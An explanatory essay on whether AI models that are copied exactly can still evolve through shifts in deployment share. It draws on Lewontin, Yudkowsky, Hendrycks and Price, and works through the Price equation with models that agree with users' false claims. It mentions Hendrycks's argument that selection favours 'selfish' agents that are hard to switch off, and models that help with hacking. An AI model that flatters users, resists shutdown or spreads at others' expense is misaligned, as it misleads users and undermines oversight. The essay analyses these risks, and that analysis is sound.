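# Selection among existing AI models when copying is exact

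## Exact copying and the claim that it stops evolution

In evolution by natural selection, a population changes because some members leave more descendants than others and those descendants resemble them. Charles Darwin described this process in animals and plants, but his description doesn't require flesh or genes, and people have speculated about evolving machines since the 1860s. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical, because a company can run one AI model in thousands of places at once, drop it when a rival does better, and build its next model on the last. Some writers conclude that AI systems will evolve. Others doubt it, partly because computers can copy files exactly, whereas evolution in nature depends on copying mistakes.

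### Weights, instances and exact copies

A modern AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts billions of weights in small steps until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. Once training ends, the weights determine how the model responds, and the developers save them in a file. To use the model, someone loads the file onto suitable chips and runs it. Each running copy is called an instance. Deployment means putting instances to use, whether in a chat app or in another company's software. A popular model may have many thousands of instances running at once.

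Two instances with the same weights can answer the same question differently. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Instances also receive different instructions and take part in different conversations. None of this changes the saved weights from which each new instance starts, so what happens to one instance does not pass to later ones, much as a parent's suntan does not pass to a child.

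A copy of a model's file can match the original in every bit. In *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far evolutionary theory applies to AI, Boudry and Friederich point out that digital copying occasionally introduces errors because of poor equipment, noise or cosmic rays. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each has about 1.1 trillion bits, so if one bit in a trillion flipped during copying, the average copy would contain about one error. But the sender can compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file, and the receiver can compute it again from the copy. If the two numbers differ, the receiver discards the copy and fetches another. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance that a randomly damaged file passes is about one in 10^77.

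Living cells also check their copies, but less strictly. According to Boudry and Friederich, DNA copying starts out with about one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair lower the rate in animal and plant cells to roughly one in ten billion or less. Even at that rate, errors steadily appear over long genomes and many generations. Errors in model weights would also have little chance to accumulate, because operators typically start instances from one stored master file. Even the ten-thousandth copy is therefore only one step away from the original.

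### Lewontin's conditions

Whether any of this rules out evolution depends on what evolution needs. The usual starting point is Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, whose summary Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin, a geneticist, named three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
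2. Differential fitness: individuals that differ also survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

In the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith quotes a 1985 restatement that describes heredity more simply: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

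Lewontin stated these conditions without specifying a mechanism of inheritance or requiring a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin also described experiments in which an enzyme copied molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube. Copying mistakes occasionally produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with RNA copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The two molecules therefore met the condition of differential fitness only when the chemical was present.

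In that experiment a copying error supplied the mutant, but for AI a broader notion of mutation is more useful. A type is a set of copies treated as identical, such as one version of one model. A mutation is any process that adds a new type, so retraining and redesign count as well as copying errors. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, studies populations of models that developers specialise, retrain on the output of other models or merge by averaging their weights, all of which are mutations in this sense. Standing variation is the differences among types that already exist when the period under study begins. Simulations of evolution commonly treat copying and mutation as separate steps. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), a child model can be an exact copy of its selected parent, and a further mutation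 step replaces some of the child's beliefs with a set probability.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects there to be many AI agents, because armies, companies and private users want different things, and expects these agents to differ in their goals, their models of the world and their skill at planning. The paper uses the word "retention" in preference to "heredity" and requires only that each generation be somewhat similar to the one before. Copying a model is enough, as is adapting an older one, imitating another agent, or training a new model from scratch with a reused dataset. On fitness, Hendrycks expects people to adopt agents that are accurate and efficient, and possibly also agents that merely seem useful or are awkward to switch off. Hendrycks concludes that selection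 will favour "selfish" agents, which spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

Hendrycks argues that exact copying gives AI an advantage over humans. An AI "could multiply itself perfectly without limit", while people need about twenty years to raise and educate a new adult, and faster generations lead to faster evolution. But the same paper cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in the population. A million perfect copies of one model have no variation, which is the basis for the objection that exact copying stops evolution.

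### The case that exact copies do not evolve

Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that exact copying stops evolution. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower mutation rates. In organisms the rate stays above zero, because greater accuracy has drawbacks and because chance outweighs the benefit of the last small improvements. Nothing similar keeps the rate above zero in a language model that reproduces by copying its own weight file. "Copying the weights is a perfect copy", Hintze writes, and a model that spreads this way "does not evolve". But Hintze allows that a small model can evolve if it trains its successor on a description that it writes itself, because it makes errors in the writing and the successor inherits them.

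The argument is older than language models. Two decades ago, some nanotechnology engineers saw exact copying as a safety feature for imagined molecular-scale machines that would build copies of themselves. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, advised against any design that could survive mutation or evolve, and suggested broadcasting encrypted building instructions to machines that carry none of their own. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, likewise said that an acceptable design should be incapable of natural evolution.

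Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on AI risk, makes a general version of this argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. The essay responds to a prediction that selection pressure will persist wherever resources are limited and competing actors pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves out how much pressure there is. By the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, the change depends on the covariance of the trait with reproduction, and covariance shrinks as variation shrinks. If one quantity ranges from 0 to 9 and another only from 50.0001 to 50.0009, the two may be so strongly correlated that knowing one tells you the other exactly, but their covariance is still tiny.

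If nanodevices' instructions are encrypted so that flipping a single bit scrambles the whole decrypted text, an error in the instructions produces gibberish, not a slightly different device. An error in assembly may produce a slightly different device, but that device still holds a clean copy of the instructions and passes it on, so its offspring come out normal. Yudkowsky finds one exception, an assembly fault that reproduces itself, as when a robot arm fails to grab a certain carbon atom and so builds another arm with the same fault. Even if such a fault were useful and cut the time a device needs to copy itself from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the faster line would need about 3,200 years of unbroken doubling to get one doubling ahead. It would run out of matter long before that, since 266 doublings, which take roughly three days, turn one device into more devices than there are atoms in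 the visible universe.

Much of this also applies to AI weights. A flipped bit in a weight file would seldom ruin the model, so the file lacks the built-in protection of Yudkowsky's encrypted instructions, but checking each copy against a checksum gives the same protection, because damaged copies are rejected. Errors in a running instance don't change the master file, just as faults in assembly don't change the instructions.

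Corporations fail Yudkowsky's test for a different reason. They compete, some of them spin off new firms, and some die. But a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, because so much of a firm's character comes from its top people, who cannot divide in two. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, no more than about four generations of selection can accumulate. A gene that gives a 3% advantage, on Yudkowsky's figures, takes 768 generations to spread, and DNA is accurate enough to last that long and to let a further gene build on the result. Yudkowsky accepts that corporations are selected, in that badly run ones go bankrupt. This one-off winnowing explains little about how the survivors work, which owes far more to people who designed them. The essay closes with a list of properties that, taken together, are enough for cumulative selection, in which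 later changes build on earlier ones:

- entities that replicate;
- substantial variation in their characteristics;
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce;
- a persistent correlation between the characteristics and reproduction;
- inheritance that stays accurate over many generations;
- frequent births, so that newcomers are a significant part of the breeding population;
- many rounds during which all of this remains true.

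Accurate inheritance is on the list, so exact copying does not in itself count against evolution. Perfectly copied nanodevices fail to meet the conditions because they do not vary. The list also sets a demanding standard, since its conditions are for selection strong enough to produce complex adaptations such as an eye or a wing. A reader commented under the essay that selection can matter a great deal without producing anything complex. If every nanodevice has a circuit that halts replication, and a mutation disables the circuit in one device, a single step of selection is enough to matter, because that device's descendants keep multiplying after all the others have stopped.

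The philosophers Boudry and Friederich follow Godfrey-Smith in treating populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including the fidelity of copying and the extent to which success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. In the clearest cases, the fidelity of copying is high, "but not so high as to rule out mutations". They consider reproduction at different rates without mutation or recombination a marginal case, and give most computer viruses as an example. Some of these viruses spread much further than others, but each copy is the same program as the last.

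Their position is slightly inconsistent here. They treat the viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, but then write that evolution by natural selection "requires" copying that is less than 100% perfect, which would exclude the viruses altogether. They also ask whether mutations in AI would come from simple copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers, and find no clear answer in Hendrycks's 2023 paper. Their main reason for doubt, however, is that people breed AI systems with foresight, as farmers breed livestock. Boudry repeated this argument in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry insist that the threat calls for regulation now, but they too write that the ability to replicate "with heritable variation" is what would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

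### Two meanings of "stops evolution"

The claim that exact copying stops evolution can mean that copying never adds a new type or, more broadly, that the mix of existing types stops changing. Suppose people use only two models, A and B, and every copy is perfect. The narrower meaning implies that copying will never produce a model C. The broader one implies that if A has 60% of all use today and B has 40%, those percentages will stay the same. Each percentage is a model's deployment share, its fraction of all AI use by some stated measure, such as the number of users or the computing time.

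Godfrey-Smith's chapter names the two kinds of explanation at issue. An origin explanation accounts for how a population first came to contain individuals of a certain kind. Given that the kinds exist, a distribution explanation accounts for why some are common and others rare, or why their frequencies have changed. The botanist Hugo de Vries, who gave the word "mutation" its modern use, strictly separated the two. In 1906 he called natural selection "only a sieve", which can remove the unfit but depends on something else to produce the variants.

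Writers who say that exact copies do not evolve seldom specify whether they mean that no new types appear or that the mix of types does not change. In their favourite examples, the distinction makes no difference. Hintze's model copies its own file, and Yudkowsky's nanodevices all follow one set of instructions. A population that starts with a single type and never gains another has no mix to change. Yudkowsky also denies that corporations evolve, but they differ from the outset, and bankruptcy changes which kinds remain. When a population starts with several types, the two claims need separate arguments.

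## The argument that selection continues without mutation

Suppose people use only two AI models, and neither ever changes. Model A agrees with a user's false claim 10% of the time, and model B does so 30% of the time. At first people make 60 million false claims a day to A and 40 million to B, so the average rate of agreement is 18%. A year later A still receives 60 million a day, but B receives 90 million, and the average is 22%. The average has risen even though every copy of A and B has the same weights as before.

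In general form, the argument has four premises:

1. Several types exist, and they differ in some trait.
2. Copying reproduces each type exactly.
3. The use of some types grows faster than the use of others.
4. Types with more of the trait tend to grow faster, or tend to grow more slowly.

It follows that the average of the trait across all use changes, although no copy ever does.

### What would make each premise false

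The conclusion follows from the premises by arithmetic. If a larger share of use goes to types with higher values, the average rises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

The first premise is empirical, and it is false for a company that runs one model in one configuration (one set of instructions, tools and settings), even if it runs a million copies. Random differences between the copies' answers don't count, because no copy passes them on. Closing a data centre in Ireland and opening a larger one in Texas changes where the copies run but not how they behave. The types also have to differ in the trait at issue. If ten models vary widely in price and speed but agree with false claims equally often, no shift in use among them can change the overall rate of agreement.

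The second premise is largely true by definition, since a copy that differs from its original in a way that matters belongs to a new type. People who think that exact copying stops evolution already accept this premise. But exact copying only keeps a model's weights constant, and the argument needs the trait to stay constant too. If B's new users make wilder claims than its old users did, B may agree with fewer of them even though its weights are the same. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, face the same problem with firms. They describe selection as changing the make-up of a population while its members' own properties stay the same, so they have to assume that firms have stable routines. If the members change as well, selection can still go on, but their changes add to its effect or cancel it.

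The third premise, also empirical, concerns relative growth. If the use of every model doubles in a year, each keeps its share. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common, because its rivals benefit just as much. Similarly, a chatbot that persuaded millions of people to try AI for the first time would gain no share if those people spread across all models in proportion to existing use.

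The fourth premise, also empirical, is the hardest to establish. A model might be used more because it is cheap or comes installed on a popular phone, and these advantages might be unrelated to how often it agrees with false claims. Hodgson and Knudsen compare two causes of death among reindeer. A wolverine that catches the slowest animals raises the average speed of the herd, whereas an avalanche that kills at random should leave it about the same.

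Growth can also depend on a trait without changing the trait's average. If most people prefer a model that is neither too agreeable nor too contrary, use will move from both extremes towards the middle. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, describes this as stabilising selection, in which the values bunch together while their average stays the same. Godfrey-Smith warns that the usual short summaries of natural selection are open to counterexamples, and stabilising selection is a counterexample to any summary that says the average must change.

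The premise is easy to satisfy when there are only a few models. If A and B are the only two and B grows faster, then growth correlates with every trait in which B exceeds A, including the length of its name. The average of each of these traits will rise, as the argument concludes, but the usage figures don't show which trait, if any, caused the growth.

### Price's general concept of selection

George Price, who devised the equation that Yudkowsky relies on, wanted a concept of selection that would cover chemistry, language and business as well as genetics. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written in about 1971 and published twenty years after Price's death, begins with two meanings of the word. In everyday use, selection means picking some items out of a set, as a shopper picks apples. In Darwin's natural selection, nobody picks, and the offspring are new individuals rather than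 a subset of the parents.

Price brought the two meanings together with a laboratory example. Several flasks hold the same kind of solution at different concentrations, and someone pours a portion of each into its own beaker. If the stronger solutions supply the larger portions, the liquid in the beakers has a higher average concentration than the liquid in the flasks did. For example, if three flasks hold a litre each, at concentrations of 1%, 2% and 3%, and someone pours out 100, 200 and 300 millilitres respectively, the average rises from 2% to about 2.3%, though the liquid in each beaker is exactly as strong as the liquid in its flask.

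Under Price's definition, selection occurs when the amounts left after a process are "non-randomly related" to a property the items had before it. This excludes "random selection", so eggs picked at random would not count as "selected eggs". The definition allows offspring to differ from their parents but doesn't require it, which makes exact copying the simplest case of selection in Price's sense. Price (1970) gives an earlier example in which nothing changes except who remains. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and the course leaves IQ unchanged, those who pass will have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled.

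Price deliberately left the reasons for the change out of the definition. The cause can be a natural force or a person's preference or calculation, and Price's own examples include the rise and fall of firms and their products. Boudry and Friederich's point that people breed AI systems with foresight therefore doesn't undermine this argument. A customer's deliberate choice shifts the average just as predation does, though foresight may affect which models spread and how dangerous the result is.

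A trait can also become more common without anyone choosing by it. If gold and silver occur together in some ore, a prospector who picks samples for their golden colour ends up with more silver too. Users who choose a model for its friendly tone might end up with one that agrees with their mistakes. Price treats the silver as indirectly selected. Some authors, following the palaeontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould, call such change "sorting" and keep "selection" for cases where the trait itself causes the increase.

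Price's definition of selection is wide enough to cover what shoppers, chemists and examiners do. It is therefore unsurprising that AI models undergo selection in this sense, and we can't infer from it how large the change will be or whether it matters. But the flasks do show that a mix can change even when every copy is exact.

### A halt to training

A more realistic case is a worldwide ban on training and retraining AI models that lets companies keep running the models they have. No new weights would appear, but customers would still change suppliers, companies would still retire models that cost too much to run, and people who had never used AI would start with whichever model their phone or employer offered. If the models that gained users were more willing to help with hacking than the models that lost them, the AI in use would become more willing on average, even though no model had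 changed.

*Darwin's LLMs*, a post by the blogger bturtel, already describes the market in a similar way, counting identical copying as heredity and developers' choices as selection. It notes that the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. The post also counts modified models, which would be illegal under the imagined ban, but downloads would still differ without them.

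Under a halt, selection couldn't move use to a model more extreme than any that existed on the first day, and once one model had all the use, the average would stop changing. Hodgson and Knudsen call this kind of process subset selection. It only removes members of a population, so each round leaves fewer until one or none remains, unless something outside the process supplies new variety. They think it could change the make-up of an industry within days. They contrast it with generative selection, in which members reproduce and imperfect copying keeps adding variants.

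Exactly copied AI models fit neither generative selection nor subset selection. They multiply, as in generative selection, but copying adds nothing new. Unlike the losers in subset selection, they need not die out. A model can fall from half of all use to a thousandth and stay on sale. A company can also bring a withdrawn model back from its archive exactly as it was, which nobody can do with an extinct species. Companies could also keep rewriting the instructions they give their models, so new configurations would keep appearing unless the ban covered those instructions too.

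### Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered Yudkowsky with the story of a nanodevice whose replication limit fails. In his comment, he granted that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but said they are not necessary for evolution to matter.

The nanodevice story depends on one mutation, but Bostrom also gives an example that needs none. The economist Robin Hanson imagined colonizers spreading through space and burning up the resources they find to move on faster. Such colonizers "might not gain much in complexity through evolution", Bostrom wrote, but a type that is very rare at the start can eventually dominate at the frontier.

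Suppose one ship in a million carries fast colonizers, and every colony sends out ships exactly like the one that founded it. The fast type reaches new places first and uses up the resources before the others arrive. After enough rounds, nearly everyone at the frontier belongs to the fast type, though no colonizer ever became faster. Slower types may still be common further back, so the size of the change depends on whether one counts the frontier or all settled space. Selection also doesn't always reduce variety from the start. As the fast type rises from one in a million to half, the population at the frontier becomes more mixed, and it becomes more uniform only after that.

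Three years earlier, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described competition among uploads, which are human minds that run on computers after a detailed scan of the brain. An upload's copies are "identical to the original" and need no time to grow up, so the population could double in days or less. Some uploads pay specialists to do their arithmetic or manage their affairs. Others prefer to do everything themselves, and they lose out over time because they are less efficient. Bostrom fears that the eventual winners may not be conscious.

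An upload that hands over part of its thinking has changed itself, so the upload story isn't a pure case of selection without mutation. But once uploads that have done this exist alongside uploads that haven't, one kind can replace the other without any copying errors. Exact copying speeds up the replacement, because each new copy of an efficient upload can start work at once.

### Units of selection and units of evolution

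Biologists have a term for things that undergo selection without producing anything new. It goes back to the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who defined a unit of evolution by three properties. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle give these as multiplication, heredity and variability, and explain variability as inexact heredity. Replicators without variability are merely "units of selection", they write, and cannot evolve by natural selection. (Biologists also use "units of selection" in a separate debate about whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* covers.)

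A population has variation if its members differ now, and variability if copying can produce new differences. A population of models A and B has variation but no variability. If B becomes more common relative to A, the population evolves under Lewontin's conditions, which require only variation, but not under Freitas and Merkle's version of Maynard Smith's definition, which requires variability.

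Even Maynard Smith's definition appears in both forms. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths*, a paper on natural selection among patterns in the brain, lists the three properties as multiplication, variation and heredity. Its picture of natural selection starts with one string of digits reading 0111 and three reading 0101. After one round of copying and removal, there are two of each. The caption allows for mutation, but the picture contains none, and the change in frequency doesn't need any. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* similarly summarises the standard view, on which variation, differences in fitness and heritability change how frequent each type is. Much of the disagreement over whether exact copies evolve is therefore about the word "evolve", since both sides can agree about what happens to A and B.

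Part of the disagreement is substantive. In the neuroscientific theory called neural Darwinism, experience strengthens some groups of brain cells from an existing stock. According to *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, this process lies halfway between ordinary learning and a true evolutionary search, in which replication keeps generating variants and selection acts on them over many rounds. Such a search can reach solutions that were not in the original stock, whereas strengthening what is already there can only find the best of it.

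The same difference matters for regulation. Müller and colleagues worry about AI systems that replicate with heritable variation outside human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, respond that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to require controls. A threshold based on the appearance of new variants would be a reasonable guard against open-ended evolution, but a shift in use from A to B would never trigger it.

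### How common a trait is and how it arose

The growth of B explains why agreement with false claims has become more common, which Godfrey-Smith would call a distribution explanation. The origin explanation, for why B agrees with them so often, is how its developers trained it.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made a related point in 1984 using the example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entry test explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can, which has more to do with lessons and parents. The philosopher Karen Neander objected that selection explains more than this when it is cumulative. Once selection has made a useful gene common, a further mutation that builds on it has many more chances to occur in an individual that already carries the gene. Selection then helps explain how a complex trait arose,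 and Godfrey-Smith agrees.

Neander's objection depends on new mutations. In a fixed set of models, B can gain every user without making a new model C any more likely to arise. Developers do release new models, and if they build the next one on whichever model sold best, selection among today's models will also influence what arises later. But building a new model requires retraining or redesign, which the argument from exact copies leaves out.

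Yudkowsky's critics are right that neither exact copying nor a ban on new models keeps the average behaviour of AI constant. Their argument doesn't depend on copying errors or on machines that redesign themselves. One round of selection may be enough to matter if the existing types of model differ widely in a dangerous trait.

But Yudkowsky is right that selection without mutation doesn't build complex adaptations. In a fixed set, selection that keeps favouring the same type eventually removes the variation it depends on. Yudkowsky estimates in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that people put hundreds or thousands of bits of design into a corporation's complex features, and that bankruptcy adds only a few by determining which firms survive. Likewise, picking one AI model out of 64 adds six bits.

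Another of Yudkowsky's comparisons, about stars, fits AI less well. A star that burns longer than its neighbours is more likely to still exist today, but later stars don't inherit whatever made it last. Yudkowsky uses this to show how little a single round of selection achieves. An AI model that outlasts its rivals, however, passes on all its traits to every new instance, because copying is exact.

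## The Price equation when copies are exact

Yudkowsky relied on the Price equation in arguing that nanodevices would not evolve. The equation splits any change in a trait's average into two parts. The first comes from some types growing faster than others, and the second comes from copies that differ from their originals. Exact copying removes the second part and leaves the first.

Suppose people use three AI models, which differ in how often they agree with a user's false claim:

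| Model | Share of use at the start | Rate of agreement with false claims | Growth factor | Share of use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.431 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.259 |

A model's growth factor is its use in one period divided by its use in the period before, and it corresponds to fitness in biology. Here A's use stayed level, B's grew by 20%, and C's grew by 50%. The average growth factor, weighted by each model's initial share, is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.16, so total use grew by 16%. A's share fell from 50% to 0.5/1.16, or about 43%, because total use grew while its own did not.

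The average rate of agreement across all use started at 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.190. With the new shares it is about 0.209, a rise of 0.0186.

### Covariance in words and numbers

The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together and low together. For each model, we multiply its growth factor minus the average growth factor by its rate of agreement minus the average rate. The product is positive if the model is above average on both or below average on both, and negative if it is above on one and below on the other. The covariance is the average of these products, again weighted by each model's share.

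A's growth factor is 0.16 below average and its rate of agreement is 0.09 below, so the product of these two differences is 0.0144. B and C are above average on both measures. B's product is 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, and C's is 0.34 × 0.21 = 0.0714. The covariance is therefore 0.5 × 0.0144 + 0.3 × 0.0004 + 0.2 × 0.0714 = 0.0216. Dividing this by the average growth factor, 1.16, gives 0.0186, the rise in the average rate of agreement.

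A third of the covariance comes from A, the model that agrees least. A's loss of share raises the average, just as C's gain does.

### The derivation

To see why the two calculations agree, write q for a model's share at the start, z for its trait and w for its growth factor. Let q′ and z′ be its share and trait at the end, and let Σ mean "add up over all models". A bar marks an average over the starting shares, so z̄ = Σqz and w̄ = Σqw. A model's new share is its old share multiplied by its growth relative to the average:

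q′ = qw/w̄

The change in the average trait, Δz̄, is the average at the end minus the average at the start:

Δz̄ = Σq′z′ − Σqz

Adding Σq′z and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it allows a regrouping:

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The sum Σ(q′ − q)z contains only changes in share. Substituting qw/w̄ for q′ turns it into (Σqwz − w̄z̄)/w̄. The part in brackets is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, which is another way to calculate the covariance. The sum Σq′(z′ − z) contains the changes in the trait itself, and the same substitution turns it into the average of w(z′ − z), divided by w̄. With E for an average over the starting shares, the result is the Price equation:

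Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w(z′ − z)]/w̄

Frank (2012) derives it in much the same way in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. The covariance term represents selection, and the term with z′ − z represents transmission. The derivation assumes nothing about genes or the shape of the data, but it requires all use at the end to trace back to some model present at the start, so a newly released model needs an extra term.

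Before applying the equation, an analyst has to choose what Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the unit, the arena, the character and the target of selection. In the example, the unit is a model, the arena is the market that the three models share, the character is the rate of agreement, and the target is growth in use. An analyst who chose companies as the units would get different numbers from the same market.

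### What exact copying removes

If every copy behaves like its original, z′ equals z for every model and the transmission term is zero. The selection term doesn't contain z′, so it stays as it was:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄

Even the economist Matthijs van Veelen, a persistent critic of how biologists use the equation, accepts this step. In *The Generalized Price Equation* (2024), he notes that without mutation the transmission term is zero "by definition" for organisms that reproduce asexually.

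The transmission term can easily outweigh selection when models change. Suppose the company behind C rewrites C's instructions so that it agrees with 30% of false claims instead of 40%, and C grows as fast as before. If the revised C counts as a continuation of the old one, the transmission term is 0.2 × 1.5 × (−0.10)/1.16 = −0.0259. The selection term is still +0.0186, so the average falls by 0.0072, to about 0.183, even though use has shifted towards the model that agrees most.

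An alternative version of the equation, which Frank also derives, splits that fall differently. It uses the covariance of growth with the traits at the end and adds the unweighted average change in the trait. Selection then contributes +0.0128 and transmission −0.0200, which again add up to −0.0072. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers this version because it keeps growth out of the transmission term, while Frank thinks that each version suits some problems. When copying is exact, the traits are the same at the end as at the start, so selection accounts for the whole change in both versions.

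### Why no variation means no change

Price also wrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. The variance of the trait is the average squared distance from its mean, which is 0.0129 for the three rates of agreement. The slope is that of the straight line that best fits growth against the trait, here 0.0216/0.0129, or about 1.67. In other words, a model that agrees with 10 percentage points more of its users' false claims tends to have a growth factor about 0.17 higher. For exact copies the equation becomes:

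Δz̄ = slope × Var(z)/w̄

With the numbers above, this is 1.67 × 0.0129/1.16, which is again 0.0186. The three models don't lie exactly on a line, but as Gardner points out, the slope multiplied by the variance gives the right answer however badly the line fits.

Now suppose that all three models agree with 20% of false claims and that their growth factors are as before. C still goes from 20% of use to 26%, but the average rate of agreement stays at 0.20 because the variance in the rates is zero, and so is the covariance. If instead the rates keep their original values and every model's use grows by a factor of 1.16, the slope is zero. No model gains share, and the average stays at 0.190.

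Small differences between models have a small effect on the average, as Yudkowsky argued. Suppose the models agree with 18.1%, 19.1% and 21.1% of false claims, so that the average is still 19% but the gaps are a tenth of their former size. If the slope is still 1.67, the variance is a hundredth of what it was, and the average rises by only about 0.02 percentage points. If the growth factors somehow remain 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the slope is ten times as steep and the average rises by 0.19 percentage points.

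### Fisher's theorem

The trait can be growth itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so putting w in place of z gives, for exact copies:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Harris (2026) derives from the Price equation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Because variance is never negative, the average growth factor cannot fall under these conditions. For models A, B and C, the variance of growth is 0.0364. Dividing it by the average growth factor, 1.16, gives an increase of 0.031, so the average rises to 1.191 if each model keeps its growth factor for another period.

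The variance in the theorem is variance in growth rates. Hendrycks cited the theorem for the idea that adaptation is faster when a population varies more, but differences between models don't add to this variance if the models all grow at the same rate.

The theorem also requires more than exact copying of weights. When z is growth, dropping the transmission term means assuming that each model's growth factor stays the same, but growth depends on customers and rivals as well as on the model. Suppose demand slows in the next period and all three growth factors drop by a tenth, to 0.9, 1.08 and 1.35. The average is then about 1.07, below the original 1.16, even though C is still gaining share from A.

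According to Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Fisher meant the theorem to isolate the part of the change in average fitness that comes from natural selection altering how common each gene is, while the genes' average effects on fitness stay fixed. He treated changes in those effects as changes in context. He didn't intend the theorem as a forecast of average fitness, and in 1941 he protested that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness.

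Harris examines what happens when the theorem's condition fails, using a model in which AIs design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Average fitness can then fall indefinitely, for instance if each program designs a single successor that is less fit than itself. But Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest value the AIs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. In this model a chance of exact copying helps selection, because a good design can persist while other programs produce worse ones.

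### One step at a time

The Price equation is an identity, meaning its two sides are equal whatever numbers go in. It would still have balanced if B had grown fastest or if all three models had shrunk. Usage figures therefore can't refute the equation, and it doesn't predict them on its own.

An analyst with usage figures for January and February can calculate each model's growth factor by dividing its February usage by its January usage, then work out how much selection took place. Alternatively, the analyst can get growth factors from another source, such as a theory of what customers want, and calculate February's average in advance. Frank calls the first use of the equation inductive and the second deductive. Only the deductive use makes a prediction, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the accuracy of the growth factors.

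A forecast for March needs new growth factors, because the equation's result, a new average, isn't enough information to start the next calculation. Biologists call this problem dynamic insufficiency. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to songs, notes that the figures for one cultural generation don't show how songs will change in the next, because the covariance may be different. Frank argues that dynamic insufficiency comes from a lack of information about the case, and that any other method with the same information would have the same problem.

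When copying is exact, the models' traits carry over unchanged and the new shares follow from the old ones, so only the next growth factors are unknown. If these factors stay constant, the calculation can continue for any number of periods, but whether they do depends on the market.

Growth can also depend on luck. C may have grown because a fire shut down a rival's data centre, and a selection term calculated from actual growth includes the effect of the fire. To exclude chance, Gardner recommends using expected growth, averaged over everything that might have happened. Usage figures record only what did happen, so expected growth has to come from a model of the market.

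### Covariance and cause

Agreement with false claims, like the silver in Price's ore, can spread without causing growth. The Price equation gives the same result whether or not agreement causes the growth. Suppose reviewers score the three models 0, 0.2 and 0.5 for friendliness, and each model's growth factor is exactly 1 plus its score. Friendliness then accounts for all the differences in growth and agreement has no effect of its own, but the average rate of agreement still rises by 0.0186.

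The standard remedy is to fit growth to several traits at once. With y for friendliness, the covariance splits as follows:

Cov(w, z) = b₁Var(z) + b₂Cov(y, z)

Here b₁ is the effect of agreement with friendliness held constant, and b₂ is the effect of friendliness with agreement held constant. In the example b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 1, so the whole change in agreement comes through friendliness. But with only three models, replacing friendliness with almost any other trait would also give a perfect fit, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can match three growth factors exactly. An analyst therefore can't tell from the fit whether friendliness, price or speed was responsible.

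Van Veelen illustrates the problem with a population of two. One parent has the gene and two offspring, and the other has no gene and no offspring. The slope is 2 and the equation balances, but two cases are far too few to estimate what the gene does. Even with complete records, the number of cases can be too small. A researcher might know what happened to every person born in the UK over several years with a one-in-a-million disorder, and still have too few cases to tell a new patient the odds of survival. Similarly, logs of a billion conversations would give precise shares and growth factors for A, B and C, but a researcher would still have only three models from which to infer what makes a model grow.

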